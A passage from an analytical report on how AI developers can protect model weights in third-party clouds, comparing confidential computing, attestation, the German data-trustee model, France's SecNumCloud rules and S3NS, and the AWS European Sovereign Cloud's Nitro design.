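6. The program copies the weights over the server's internal connection, called PCIe, into the accelerators' memory. Two terabytes won't fit on one accelerator, so the program spreads them over several. They stay there while the model serves users.

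If the developer becomes suspicious, it can switch off its key manager. AWS calls the proxy a "kill switch", but it stops only new requests to encrypt or decrypt. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains that an attached volume continues to work because the data key is already loaded. The next attempt to attach the volume will fail. Until then the model can keep running, and whoever copied the weights still has the copy.

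If the developer had encrypted the file before uploading it, the Nitro card would have passed on ciphertext. The developer's program would have decrypted the weights in main memory, so plaintext would first exist at step 5 rather than step 4. The developer would then not have to trust the storage systems, but would still have to trust the hypervisor's administrators.

Weights are even harder to protect during training, because they are created in plaintext in accelerator memory, and only saved copies are encrypted. Encrypting those copies does not prevent exposure during the weeks or months when the provider's machines are producing the weights.

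### Isolated memory, attestation and key release

Use case 6 assumes that if the provider's machines need plaintext, the provider can have it too. Confidential computing tries to separate the two.

AMD, Intel and Arm each have a version of confidential computing that protects a whole virtual machine. In *AMD SEV-SNP*, Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain the design of AMD's version, SEV-SNP. They work for a confidential-computing company, so they have an interest in the technology, but they are specific about its limits.

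A small security processor on the AMD chip generates a separate encryption key for each protected virtual machine. The memory controller encrypts data when it leaves the chip for main memory and decrypts it when it returns. The hypervisor never has the key, so an administrator who copies the memory gets ciphertext. When the hypervisor takes over, the chip also encrypts the contents of its registers, the small stores that hold the values it is working on.

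Encryption alone does not stop a hostile administrator from tampering with memory. The hypervisor decides where in physical memory each piece of data goes, so the administrator could swap two encrypted pieces, or put back an old one, without decrypting them. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table of which memory belongs to which virtual machine, and the hardware checks it on every relevant access.

Attestation lets the developer check remotely that this protection is switched on and that the right program is running. The security processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the virtual machine's starting contents changes. It puts the hash in a report and signs the report with a key derived from secrets set in the chip during manufacture. Anyone can check the signature using AMD's certificates.

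ANSSI recommends releasing secrets only after this check. For weights, the sequence would be:

1. The provider starts a protected virtual machine from an image that contains the model-serving program but no secrets, since the provider can read the image.
2. The virtual machine requests an attestation report and has it include a key for a secure connection.
3. The developer's key service, running outside the provider's cloud, checks the signature, the firmware version and the hash against a list of programs it has approved.
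4. If everything matches, it sends the data key over that connection, which the hypervisor can't read.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected memory.

Under this arrangement, the developer's key manager releases the key only to one known program on one kind of chip. This improves on external key management, where the key manager releases a key because the provider's service requested it. The arrangement also adds another point of failure, since an outage at the key service would stop new copies of the model from starting.

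The hash in an attestation report only identifies the program, so the report will still be valid if the approved program has a flaw that lets a user extract the weights.

### Extending the protection to GPUs

AMD's trust boundary ends at the edge of the processor. Asad and colleagues list everything attached over PCIe as untrusted, including the accelerators. Even perfect protection of the weights inside the processor would achieve very little if the processor then sent them unencrypted to an ordinary GPU.

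Nvidia added confidential computing to its data-centre GPUs with the H100 generation. The GPU has its own identity key and produces an attestation report, which the protected virtual machine checks before it sends anything. The virtual machine and the GPU then agree on a key and encrypt the traffic between them. The weights are in plaintext inside the GPU, but the hardware blocks the host server from reading them. When a model is spread over several GPUs, the links between them also need protection.

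The table follows the same weight file under three arrangements.

| Place | Storage service encrypts, ordinary server | Developer encrypts, ordinary server | Developer encrypts, confidential server and GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's storage | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Provider's disk card | **First plaintext** | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Processor and main memory | Plaintext | **First plaintext** | **First plaintext**, inside the processor only; encrypted in main memory |
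| Link to the GPU | Plaintext | Plaintext | Encrypted |
| GPU | Plaintext, open to the host | Plaintext, open to the host | Plaintext, closed to the host |

### Whom the developer still has to trust

The developer relies first on the hardware makers, AMD or Intel and also Nvidia, to have built the chips without back doors, to protect their signing keys and to write sound firmware. Asad and colleagues describe this as swapping trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one. The *Technology brief* from Switzerland's national cybersecurity centre (NCSC) says that the operator has no access only "provided that the hardware fully meets the confidentiality requirements". ANSSI also assumes that the provider does not collude with the manufacturer. That assumption matters a lot for AI because the two are the same company when the provider designs the accelerator itself, as Amazon does with Trainium.

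The provider also supplies part of the software inside the protected machine. A virtual machine needs firmware to start, and a virtual security chip often records the later stages of start-up. Cloud companies typically provide both, and some run the chip outside the protected memory. In October 2025 ANSSI found that no cloud offering of confidential virtual machines let customers verify the whole start-up chain. A rogue administrator could use any unverified part to insert altered code. Customers who rent whole servers can close these gaps, but ANSSI says this takes expert engineering.

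Using the provider's other services undoes much of the protection. If the developer's program gets its keys from the provider's key service, or the provider's monitoring software runs inside the virtual machine, the developer has to trust the provider again.

Some information also leaks past the encryption. The protected machine shares parts of the processor with the hypervisor, which can measure how long operations take and choose when to interrupt them. Researchers have repeatedly used such side channels to recover secrets. AMD has closed some of them on current chips, but manufacturers do not promise to stop them all.

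ANSSI considers confidential computing worth switching on as an extra layer of protection, but says it can't protect data against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. ANSSI recommends that a customer who regards its provider as potentially hostile change provider or use dedicated hardware in premises it controls. It also concludes that the technology does not by itself meet the SecNumCloud rules against exposure to non-European law.

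Asad and colleagues are more confident than ANSSI, mainly because they describe what the design is supposed to guarantee, while ANSSI also considers ten years of researchers getting around such designs. ANSSI's view should count for more with frontier weights, because a frontier developer, unlike a hospital, can't reasonably hope that nobody will spend months attacking its particular server.

Confidential computing still provides considerable protection against individual employees. Without it, an administrator with the right permissions can copy a server's memory remotely, rather than needing a working exploit against patched hardware or physical access to the machine.

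### Physical attacks on the protections

Several research teams have used access to the machine to attack the processor's protections. BadRAM, published in 2025, affected AMD's SEV-SNP. Later that year, Battering RAM and TEE.fail broke protections on both Intel and AMD server processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defences, reports that the two later attacks require someone to install a device inside the machine, and that a proper fix requires changing the processor's memory encryption hardware, not just software updates.

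Manufacturers don't promise to prevent physical attacks, but AMD has responded to BadRAM with firmware that checks the memory when a server starts and records the check in the attestation report. A developer's key service can refuse any machine whose report lacks that record. Asad and colleagues argue that the attacks confirm physical access belongs outside the threat model. That is a fair defence of AMD's specification, but it doesn't help a customer who wants to keep out the company that owns the building.

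*TEE Anchor* also notes that machines in a cloud provider's guarded data centre are harder to attack this way than machines elsewhere. This security helps against outsiders but not against the provider, which employs the guards and decides who may open a server. A developer using this design therefore still has to trust the provider as the owner of the hardware, while distrusting it as the administrator of the hypervisor.

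Attestation can't even fully verify where the server is. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) notes that attestation reports do not reveal who is hosting the machine. A genuine chip in an attacker's laboratory can produce a valid report, so the developer needs other evidence that the server is in the data centre it is paying for.

Some attacks don't require physical access to the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind attestation from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. An attacker with that secret can forge attestation reports for those processors. A developer can set its key service to reject that generation, but weights already released to those machines may have been exposed.

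How much these attacks matter depends on who the developer is trying to keep out. A technician acting alone would have to install equipment in a working server without colleagues noticing, which is difficult but possible. A provider that decided to steal the weights could do the same work openly within its own organisation. The position on legal orders is less clear, but a court probably could not use the CLOUD Act to make a provider attack its own processors. Confidential computing therefore probably protects better against an ordinary demand for data than against a hostile provider.

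## Clouds run by a local company on licensed technology

Confidential computing is meant to keep the provider's staff out of machines they still run. A more direct approach is to have a local company run the machines with software supplied by the hyperscaler. The local company holds the administrator accounts, controls the buildings and receives the legal orders. If the hyperscaler's employees can't reach the data, the hyperscaler should be unable to hand it over when served with an order.

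How well this arrangement works depends on how much the local company controls. In Microsoft Cloud Germany, a German company controlled access, but the service was still Microsoft's. In France, S3NS, a Thales company, runs an entire cloud on Google's software, under rules that limit what Google may own and what data it could obtain.

### The German data trustee

Microsoft (2015) announced that it would offer its Azure cloud platform and its office software from two new data centre regions in Magdeburg and Frankfurt. T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, would act as "data trustee". Microsoft could access customers' data only with permission from the customer or T-Systems, and if T-Systems gave permission, Microsoft's engineers had to work under the trustee's supervision.

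A technical article published by Microsoft explains the procedure:

1. Microsoft's engineers had no standing rights to customer data. An engineer who needed access had to give a reason connected with running the service, such as an incident or a customer's support call.
2. The request covered a defined set of systems and a defined period.
3. T-Systems decided whether to grant it. Microsoft had no way to grant itself access.
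4. T-Systems' staff followed the session and watched the engineer work.
5. The access rights expired automatically at the end of the period. The system logged the process in a place that Microsoft couldn't reach.

The same applied to the buildings, where T-Systems approved each visit and escorted Microsoft's staff and subcontractors.

Microsoft also handed the issuing of digital certificates to an outside certification authority, which had to approve every new one. The parts of a cloud use these certificates to identify each other, so a company that can issue them could impersonate one of those parts and read the traffic. The two regions exchanged data over a line leased from a German provider. They shared only a small index with the rest of Azure. The index sent each customer's login to Germany and contained no user data or passwords.

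Sources differ on who operated the cloud. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2015) wrote before the launch that Microsoft would build, pay for and operate the data centres. Microsoft's later documentation describes the trustee as the operator. According to Deutsche Telekom, T-Systems controlled the data centres from control centres in Berlin and Magdeburg, and monitored hardware that followed Microsoft's global standard. T-Systems seems to have controlled access and monitored the machines, while Microsoft supplied nearly everything that ran on them.

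This was strong protection against a single dishonest employee at Microsoft, who would have had to deceive T-Systems and then steal data while someone watched. But an escort can more easily notice an engineer opening the wrong mailbox than one running an unfamiliar diagnostic program that also copies data.

The trustee had even less control over what Microsoft put into the software. Nextcloud's *Microsoft and Telekom no longer offer cloud storage under German jurisdiction* suggests that a foreign government could perhaps have forced Microsoft to build in a back door. Nextcloud sells competing software, but the risk follows from the design, because a session log records what engineers do, not what the program does by itself.

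The legal protection was uncertain too. Under the CLOUD Act, a US court would have had to decide whether Microsoft still had "control" of data that it could reach only with a German company's consent. Directions on Microsoft noted that no American or European court had tested the trustee model. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud*, a law article, treats "Data Trust" clouds as one of three distinct models and argues that policymakers had failed to appreciate these technical differences. The trustee's veto would have given Microsoft a serious argument that it lacked control, but a judge might have rejected it because Microsoft had designed the arrangement and signed the contracts behind it.

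### Why Microsoft withdrew the offer

Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for the German cloud and adding services to it in August 2018. It said customers' needs had shifted and the cloud's isolation limited the flexibility and consistency they wanted. It was building new regions in Berlin and Frankfurt that would keep customers' core data in Germany but connect to its global network. According to Microsoft's *Welcome to Azure Germany*, the company announced on 30 September 2020 that the old cloud would close on 29 October 2021.

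The isolation that Microsoft cited as the problem also protected the data. *Changes to Azure Germany Operations*, an article on the IT news site Petri, describes the drawbacks for customers. A company could not add the German service to its existing Microsoft account, so it had to administer two systems. The German service also cost more and received new features late. Nextcloud, citing the newspaper Handelsblatt, reports that the service was unpopular and lost Microsoft more than €100 million, but that figure comes second-hand from a competitor.

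The price and missing features are enough to explain the weak sales. Microsoft announced the new regions in March 2018, the month Congress passed the CLOUD Act, but didn't mention the law in its explanation. The closure is therefore evidence that too few customers would pay for the trustee, but little evidence of whether T-Systems could keep Microsoft out.

T-Systems controlled access to the cloud but couldn't keep it running on its own, so when Microsoft withdrew, customers had 13 months to move.

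### What SecNumCloud 3.2 requires

France set out its conditions in a public standard, ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d’informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022). ANSSI grants the SecNumCloud qualification to individual cloud services that meet the standard. Most of the requirements cover ordinary security, such as access rights, encryption, logging and buildings. Version 3.2, dated 8 March 2022, mainly added protection against non-European law, in the six parts of requirement 19.6.

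| Part | What it requires |
|---|---|
| a | The provider has its registered office, central administration and principal establishment in an EU country |
| b | Non-EU companies hold no more than 24% of the provider's capital or votes individually, and no more than 39% together. They have no veto under a contract or the company's statutes, and no such right to appoint a majority of its governing bodies |
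| c | A non-EU company, or one under non-EU control, whose services the provider uses has no technical possibility of obtaining the data |
| d | Any such company guarantees that the provider can continue to operate autonomously, or has SecNumCloud qualification itself |
| e | The service respects fundamental rights and EU values; the assessment may consider the provider's links with foreign governments |
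| f | The provider tells customers within a month about any change that could affect its compliance with these rules |

The ownership caps include indirect holdings, so an American company can't avoid them by buying shares through an Irish subsidiary. Two American shareholders with 20% each would be under the individual limit but together exceed the joint one. The ban on vetoes matters at least as much as the caps, because a supplier with 10% of the shares and a contractual veto over the budget could have more influence than a passive investor with 24%.

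Part c is the most relevant to secrecy. It requires the supplier to be technically unable to obtain the data, so a promise not to look at them would not be enough. This is close to the test for being outside the trust boundary. The rule protects customers' own data and technical data that contain information about them, including administrators' identities, logs, certificates and access settings.

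Part d deals with the problem that ended the German trustee. Operating autonomy means that the provider can maintain the service with its own skills or with services available from at least two other companies. The text does not specify how long the provider must be able to do this, which matters a lot when one supplier writes most of the software.

Chapter 19 also requires the provider to store and process customer data and technical data in the EU, and its administrators to work from there. The provider may offer customer support from outside the EU if it documents which operations the support staff can carry out, and controls and supervises their access from inside the EU. That list of operations matters to a customer with a valuable secret, because support staff sometimes need to see the data to fix a problem. Chapter 19 specifies where administrators must work but not their nationality.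 A separate chapter covers recruitment and conditions of employment.

The service contract must be governed by the law of an EU country and let the customer leave without penalty if the service loses its qualification. The provider must also give customers, on request, the information they need to assess the risk that non-EU law applies to their data, so ANSSI probably does not assume that qualification eliminates this risk.

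Requirement 19.6 limits who can own the provider, but it doesn't forbid the provider or its parent from doing business abroad. A foreign order can therefore still arrive through a subsidiary, as the Canadian one did at OVHcloud. ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering* lists OVHcloud among the companies with SecNumCloud qualification, but the qualification applies to particular services rather than the whole company, so the Canadian case doesn't show that a qualified service leaked anything.

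### Who owns and runs S3NS

Thales, the French defence and technology group, announced a partnership with Google Cloud in October 2021 and created S3NS the following year. S3NS's product, PREMI3NS, offers much of Google's cloud from data centres in France.

Thales called S3NS "fully controlled by the Group" when it launched the company, while an English version of its announcement said "majority owned and controlled by Thales". Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* calls it a joint venture with Google. These descriptions can all be true, since a company can control a joint venture without owning all of it, but none of them gives Google's share. Forrester's *S3NS Summit Highlights Sovereignty And Trusted Cloud Progress* notes that the SecNumCloud rules limit Google to 24%. A holding of that size, without a veto or the power to appoint most of the board, would not let Google instruct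 S3NS's managers.

Google normally runs its own cloud, but for S3NS it provides the technology, software, and analytics and AI components, while S3NS operates and secures the infrastructure and data centres. Thales says S3NS has nearly 200 employees in France. According to Thales' *S3NS announces SecNumCloud qualification for PREMI3NS, its trusted cloud offering*, only S3NS employees operate and manage the service.

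Victor Vuillard, the technical and security director of S3NS, says Google helped the company run the services independently and break "all possible dependencies with the rest of their environment". That probably took a lot of engineering, because hyperscalers design their regions to work as parts of one global system. Thales claims nobody had operated a Google Cloud region autonomously before. S3NS monitors the infrastructure from its own security centre, and a second Thales team also monitors it.

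The remaining link between S3NS and Google is the supply of software. S3NS quarantines Google's updates before installing them and has access to the source code.

| | Microsoft Cloud Germany | S3NS |
|---|---|---|
| Whose service | Microsoft's | S3NS's |
| Who controls administrators' access | T-Systems | S3NS |
| Supplier's access to customer data | Temporary, with permission and an escort | None; SecNumCloud requires that it be technically impossible |
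| If the supplier withdraws | The cloud closed | S3NS can continue to run the software it has, but without new updates |

S3NS removes Google's administrators and support engineers from the trust boundary, along with anyone who steals their credentials. Its own administrators take their place, and without further protection they have the same powers as Google's staff in an ordinary region. There are far fewer of them, which helps, but a small company may find it harder than Google would to withstand a state-backed attacker.

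### The qualification of December 2025

ANSSI qualified "Cloud de confiance S3NS", a service provided by Thales Cloud Sécurisé, on 17 December 2025 (*Décision de qualification d'un service*, 2025). The qualification covers infrastructure, platforms and services for running containers, which are programs packaged with the files they need. According to Thales, this amounts to more than twenty services, including virtual machines, storage and databases.

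The decision does not cover finished applications. If a software company sells an accounting program that runs on S3NS, the customer can't assume the qualification covers the program or the people who maintain it.

Article 1 makes the qualification subject to conditions of use in an annex. The only condition there recommends that users follow the SecNumCloud framework's advice to customers, so the annex adds no technical restriction on S3NS or Google beyond those in the framework. Article 3 separately requires the provider to honour its commitments under the qualification process.

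The decision is valid for three years, until December 2028. Thales says ANSSI's process includes annual audits and a full review every three years. Under the framework, the provider must also commission an independent review of any major change that could affect the service, including its architecture and configuration, and this review must include a penetration test of customers' administration interfaces. The decision alone gives a customer little to examine, because it is three pages long and refers to evaluation reports without describing their findings.

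### "Immunity" and protection

Thales's press release on the qualification says that PREMI3NS "offers immunity from non-European extraterritorial laws". Article 2 of the decision uses a weaker word, "protection". It attests that the service meets recommendation R9 of the French state's policy on cloud use, and in particular that it offers "une protection vis-à-vis du droit extra-européen" (protection against non-European law).

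The French government, like Thales, has used the stronger term. In June 2023 it told parliament that the SecNumCloud criteria guaranteed the "immunité" of sensitive data from foreign laws with extraterritorial reach. In March 2026 it answered a question by Duby-Muller (*Choix d'un cloud souverain pour les entreprises publiques stratégiques*) by referring instead to a high level of protection, including against unauthorised access through such laws.

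"Protection" is more accurate, because the arrangement's strength depends on which company receives the order. Suppose a US court orders Google to produce a file that a French hospital stores with S3NS. Google has no administrator account there and, if S3NS complies with requirement 19.6, no technical means of obtaining the file, so it can truthfully answer that it doesn't have the file and can't get it. The court would have to order Google to hide something in an update, and it is doubtful that the CLOUD Act allows such an order.

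An order to Thales would be more awkward. A US court might decide that Thales's subsidiaries in the United States gave it jurisdiction over the parent company. It could then ask whether Thales controlled data held by a subsidiary that Thales itself describes as fully controlled. Thales could object that French law forbids it to comply, as OVHcloud did in Canada, and the French government would probably support it. But the safety of the hospital's data would then depend on Thales continuing to refuse, because it would still be able to produce them.

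French authorities can also order S3NS to hand over data, and SecNumCloud doesn't prevent this. A French ministry has no reason to object, but a foreign company that moves its secrets to S3NS adds France to the governments that can demand them.

### The critics' case

In *Offre Google Cloud-Thales*, a written question to the government published in July 2022, Philippe Latombe objected that S3NS was using the name "Cloud de confiance" (trusted cloud) two years before it expected the service to be ready. Latombe, who later challenged the EU-US data framework in court, feared that buyers would confuse the service with the government's label of the same name and sign contracts for an interim product without the legal protections.

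Latombe also asked who really controlled S3NS. Thales was then its sole shareholder, with €10,000 in capital, although the partners had announced a joint company, and Latombe wondered whether another entity was hidden from the public. He argued that the CLOUD Act would apply if Google had de facto control of S3NS. He had also heard that S3NS would have three days to check each software release, which he thought far too short if Google delivered several months' work by hundreds of engineers at once. He asked what would stop American agencies from using a back door.

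The government replied in June 2023 that S3NS would have to meet all the SecNumCloud criteria like any other applicant, and it quoted the ownership caps and the bans on vetoes and board control. This is a reasonable answer on formal control. ANSSI has since examined and qualified the finished service, which also weakens Latombe's suspicion about hidden ownership. But in its reply the government did not mention the three days or the back doors.

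It also left out control that doesn't come from owning shares. S3NS can sell its main product only while Google keeps supplying it, so Google could influence prices, product plans or the terms of the next contract. It is harder to see how Google could use this dependence to get access to a customer's files, because S3NS would have to break the rules its qualification depends on and risk losing its customers.

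### What ANSSI says it guarantees

ANSSI's director, Vincent Strubel, testified under oath on 30 April 2026 before the parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependencies, which Latombe chaired. The hearing record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2026), contains the agency's clearest account of what the qualification promises.

He said that SecNumCloud offers the strongest guarantee available today against the effects of extraterritorial law. The technology may be foreign, as long as a European company operates it and the foreign supplier has no access to the data and no role in daily operations.

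Strubel also told the inquiry that customers still have to trust the operator, even with encryption and confidential computing. SecNumCloud therefore guarantees protection by the operator against third parties, but not protection from the operator itself. This is why the operator has to be European.

This arrangement may be right for a ministry, because Thales is a French company that French courts can punish, and the ministry already trusts it with defence contracts. It is less suitable for a customer that wants to keep every operator out. A model developer that moved its weights to such a cloud would exclude Google's administrators but would have to trust Thales's, unless it added its own technical protections.

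Members of the inquiry also asked whether a foreign government could have the service turned off with a "kill switch". Strubel said that this scenario doesn't apply to a qualified cloud, because the supplier has no role in running it. This arrangement improves on an ordinary region, where the hyperscaler can close a customer's account in minutes.

The protection is temporary, however. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked how long a service could run without updates. Strubel gave no figure, but said that security would deteriorate quickly and that a long interruption would be a major problem for any type of cloud. If Europe lost access to updates, he said, the situation would soon become untenable. S3NS could probably keep its machines running after a cut-off, but each new vulnerability would be harder to repair because the engineers who know the code best work for Google.

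Strubel rejected the label "hybrid" for S3NS as misleading. He pointed out that every SecNumCloud service contains non-European technology, such as operating systems, databases or virtualisation software. His argument is sound on access to data, where the origin of a component matters less than who can log in to the machine. It is less convincing on continuity, because a provider that assembles its cloud from many components can replace one of them, while S3NS takes almost its whole platform from a single company.

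### Whether customers will pay for it

Microsoft Cloud Germany, the trustee service, failed because it sold too little, so demand matters to anyone who plans to rely on S3NS for years. The German service had to persuade its customers, whereas France requires some customers to use services that meet its standards. Under a law of May 2024, state bodies that outsource the hosting of particularly sensitive data must choose a service that meets SecNumCloud's criteria for security and protection from foreign law. Strubel said that operators of vital infrastructure must also use a qualified service for any critical system they put in the cloud.

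The French market is still small. According to the government's reply to Duby-Muller, cloud purchases through UGAP, the main public purchasing body, rose from €52 million in 2024 to €84 million in 2025. Purchases of SecNumCloud services from European suppliers grew only from €20 million to €22 million, so their share fell from about 38% to 26%. S3NS received its qualification two weeks before the end of 2025, so these figures mostly reflect purchases made before a qualified service offered Google's range of services.

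S3NS has found customers outside the state. About thirty organisations tested the service before it qualified, and EDF, the French electricity company, chose it for strategic data. Thales uses the service for its internal systems and engineering, which gives Thales a strong reason to keep it secure.

Thales and Google are now extending the model to Germany. Thales says the German cloud is available as a preview, and it aims for general availability by the end of 2026. Customers will be able to recover from a failure in one country by using the cloud in the other. Aviation Defence Universe's *Thales Announces Strategic Partnership with Google Cloud* reports that Thales will fully own and control the German company that runs the cloud, a simpler arrangement than a joint venture.

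### Bleu and Delos

Bleu applies the same model to Microsoft's software in France. The telecoms company Orange and the consultancy Capgemini created it to offer Azure and Microsoft's office programs from a separate French cloud. ActuIA reported that Bleu was waiting for SecNumCloud qualification and expected it in the first half of 2026. On 30 April 2026, Strubel told the inquiry that S3NS was the only qualified "hybrid" service, so Bleu had not yet qualified. Until ANSSI qualifies it, customers can rely only on the owners' assurance that Microsoft can't obtain the data.

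Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, was set up to run Microsoft's cloud locally for German public bodies. Unlike in the old trustee model, the provider is meant to be a German company rather than Microsoft. Germany has not adopted a demanding certification comparable to SecNumCloud, Strubel told the inquiry, so Delos can't get an equivalent national verdict on whether it shuts out its American supplier. A German agency that wants the assurance a French ministry gets from ANSSI would have to examine Delos's contracts, staff access and software supply itself.

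## The AWS European Sovereign Cloud

Amazon opened the AWS European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, on 15 January 2026. Amazon supplies, operates and owns this cloud, whereas in France, Thales owns and runs S3NS and Google only supplies the software. Amazon has separated the new cloud from the rest of AWS by giving it its own machines, login system and staff, and four German companies to run it.

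For a customer who wants to keep Amazon out, this separation works much better against an AWS engineer in Seattle than against the shareholder that appoints the German directors.

### A separate partition

AWS normally sells its regions as parts of one system. A customer can use a single account to rent machines in Frankfurt and Virginia, and some functions run in only one region. When AWS's Virginia region failed in October 2025, customers elsewhere had trouble changing users' permissions because that part of the identity system depended on Virginia.

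The European Sovereign Cloud is a separate partition, AWS's name for a group of regions with its own accounts and identity system. AWS already had partitions for China and the US government. According to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, accounts don't work across partitions, so existing customers have to open a new one. An access key stolen from a customer's ordinary AWS account therefore doesn't work in the European Sovereign Cloud.

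The control plane is also in the EU. Amazon (2026) says this includes the systems for identity, billing and usage metering, and that customers can keep in the EU all the metadata they create, such as roles, permissions, labels and configurations. An AI developer would want to protect these records even if nobody could read its weights, because they can show how many accelerators it rents and which of its employees can use them.

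The cloud has its own name servers, which tell computers where on the network to find a service. It also has its own root certificate authority, which issues certificates that verify the identity of the cloud's parts. An Amazon subsidiary holds these certificates, whereas an outside company issued those for Microsoft Cloud Germany. A dedicated security centre in Europe watches for intrusions.

### The German companies and their staff

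The parent company, AWS European Sovereign Cloud GmbH, has three subsidiaries. One employs the people who operate the services, one owns and operates the infrastructure, and one holds the certificates. The cloud has two managing directors. Stéphane Israël, who used to run the rocket company Arianespace, manages its operations. Stefan Hoechbauer oversees governance and compliance, and also runs AWS's sales in Germany and central Europe.

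The parent company has an advisory board of five EU citizens who live in the EU. AWS lists three members with senior posts at Amazon, in public policy, engineering and the legal department. The two independent members are Philippe Lavigne, a retired French general who held a senior NATO command, and Sinéad McSweeney, a former Twitter executive. In June 2025 Amazon had planned a board of four with at least one independent member. The current board has one more independent member than that minimum, but independent members are still in the minority.

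European customers sign their contracts with Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL in Luxembourg rather than with any of these German companies, just as they would for AWS's ordinary regions. Under AWS's service terms, only the Luxembourg company has obligations to the customer.

AWS (2025) guarantees in its contract addendum for the cloud that only "AWS European Sovereign Cloud Staff" will operate it, support its customers and control its technical systems. These staff must work for an AWS company registered in the EU, be in the EU while they do the job, and be EU residents or citizens. An American who lives in Berlin therefore qualifies, and so does a French citizen who lives in New York and flies in to work. The addendum doesn't apply to AWS Professional Services, the company's paid consultants, so a developer that hires them has to control their access itself.

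AWS plans to eventually have only EU citizens operate the cloud, reasoning that they have lasting ties to the EU. After the launch, AWS still described a "blended team" of residents and citizens, and it gave no date for completing the change. The change would reduce the staff's exposure to US courts, which can subpoena American citizens who live abroad. Some exposure would remain, since an EU citizen may also be a US citizen.

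### Four kinds of promise

AWS's promises about this cloud differ in what AWS would have to do to break them. If technology enforces a promise, AWS would have to change the system first. If only a contract enforces it, AWS could break it, and the customer could then bring a claim. Company law enforces some promises through the duties of directors and the rights of shareholders. The rest are stated intentions, which AWS can drop without breaching anything. CCS Insight's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Launch* (2026), an analyst's commentary, recommends a similar test to buyers.

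| Promise | What enforces it | Who could change it | Who has checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts from other AWS regions don't work here | Technology | AWS's engineers | Private auditors, on one date |
| Staff outside the EU have no technical means of reaching customers' content | Technology, repeated in the contract | AWS's engineers | Private auditors, on one date |
| Nobody at AWS can read a running virtual machine's memory | Technology, repeated in the contract | AWS, with new server software | Consultants, who reviewed the design in 2023 |
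| Only qualifying staff operate the cloud | Contract | AWS, by revising its standard terms | Private auditors, on one date |
| AWS contests government demands that conflict with EU law | Contract | AWS, by revising its standard terms | Nobody can check this in advance |
| The cloud can run indefinitely if cut off from the outside world | Contract, but only as a statement about the design | AWS | Customers have to ask AWS for test results |
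| Directors act in the German company's interest | Company law | Parliament can change the duty; Amazon can change the directors | A court, if there is a dispute |
| Directors and advisers have special rights under the company's articles | Company law | Amazon, as shareholder | Anyone can read the articles |
| Only EU citizens will operate the cloud | Stated intention | AWS | Nobody; there is no deadline |

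The promise to run indefinitely is harder to classify than the others. Amazon says the cloud has no critical dependencies on infrastructure outside the EU, and that authorised staff can get a replica of its source code in exceptional cases. In the addendum, AWS commits to keeping customers' data retrievable and the services staffed and secure without that infrastructure. CCS Insight advises buyers to ask what counts as a critical dependency, which services would degrade first, and how AWS has tested the cloud in isolation.

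### What the contract is worth

The addendum applies automatically to every account in the cloud, but it is part of the standard terms, which AWS's customer agreement lets the company revise at any time by posting a new version on its website. Customers accept the revision by continuing to use the service. AWS promises 12 months' notice of certain events, such as closing the region, but not of changes to the addendum. A large AI developer could probably negotiate terms that AWS can't revise alone, and it would need to, because otherwise AWS could withdraw the contractual promises in the table at any time.

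The customer agreement also caps AWS's liability at the fees paid for the affected services over the previous 12 months, and excludes liability for the value of the customer's content. Suppose a developer pays €50 million a year for the servers that hold a model that cost €1 billion to train. If AWS broke its promise and the weights leaked, the developer could claim at most €50 million, and possibly much less. The law may override these limits in some cases, such as deliberate misconduct. Even so, the standard contract gives AWS little financial reason to protect a very valuable secret, compared with the business it would lose if customers found out about the leak.

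In one clause, AWS promises not to use a customer's content or usage data to compete with the customer's products. That would prohibit Amazon from copying a developer's weights to improve its own models, but the developer would still have to discover the copying before it could sue.

The contract protects customers less against a cut-off than the cloud's name suggests. AWS must normally give 12 months' notice before it closes the region, but the customer agreement lets it end any single customer's contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. It can also end the contract immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", which covers more than binding orders. AWS could rely on that clause if the US sanctioned a customer, as it did the International Criminal Court's prosecutor.

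### How Nitro removes operators' access

The strongest promise in the table concerns the memory of running machines, where a model's weights are in plaintext. On older cloud servers, administrators could log in to a management system that ran alongside the customers' virtual machines. That system handled the machines' disk and network traffic and had power over the hypervisor. In the Nitro System, the server design behind all virtual machines that AWS has launched since early 2018, AWS divided this work among three components:

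1. Nitro cards control the server and handle its storage and network traffic.
2. The Nitro security chip helps the server start securely and blocks unauthorised changes to its firmware.
3. The Nitro hypervisor, a deliberately small program, keeps the virtual machines apart.

None of these components has a login for staff. Operators can maintain a server only through a fixed set of commands sent over an administrative interface. AWS says the interface checks the operator's identity and permissions and logs every command, and that none of the commands gives access to customer data. These restrictions apply even to operators with the highest privileges.

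Nitro's restrictions on operators are much better than a rule that forbids staff to look, because a dishonest operator, or an intruder using the operator's account, would have no command for copying memory. But the protection consists of AWS's own hardware and software, so the customer has to trust AWS to have built them as described and to keep them that way. The restrictions also don't encrypt memory against the hypervisor, whereas AMD's confidential computing does.

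All of the sovereign cloud's rented servers use Nitro, which was not true of any earlier AWS region. The service terms back this design with a contractual promise that AWS staff have no technical means to read, copy or alter content on these servers or on encrypted disk volumes attached to them. The promise doesn't cover every AWS service. AWS says that "many" of its core services are designed to give operators no access, and it names its key management service as one. For the cloud as a whole, it promises only that no operator outside the EU can reach customers' content. A developer that runs its model on rented servers gets the stronger promise, but may get only the weaker one if it passes the weights through another AWS service.

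### What NCC Group examined

AWS hired NCC Group, a British cybersecurity company, to review its claims about Nitro. In *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, Redford and Kuan (2023) examined seven of them. Four are that AWS staff can't log in to a server, reach customers' content through administrative commands, read encrypted disks or read encrypted network traffic. The other three are that every command requires authentication and authorisation, that the system logs every command, and that servers run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service.

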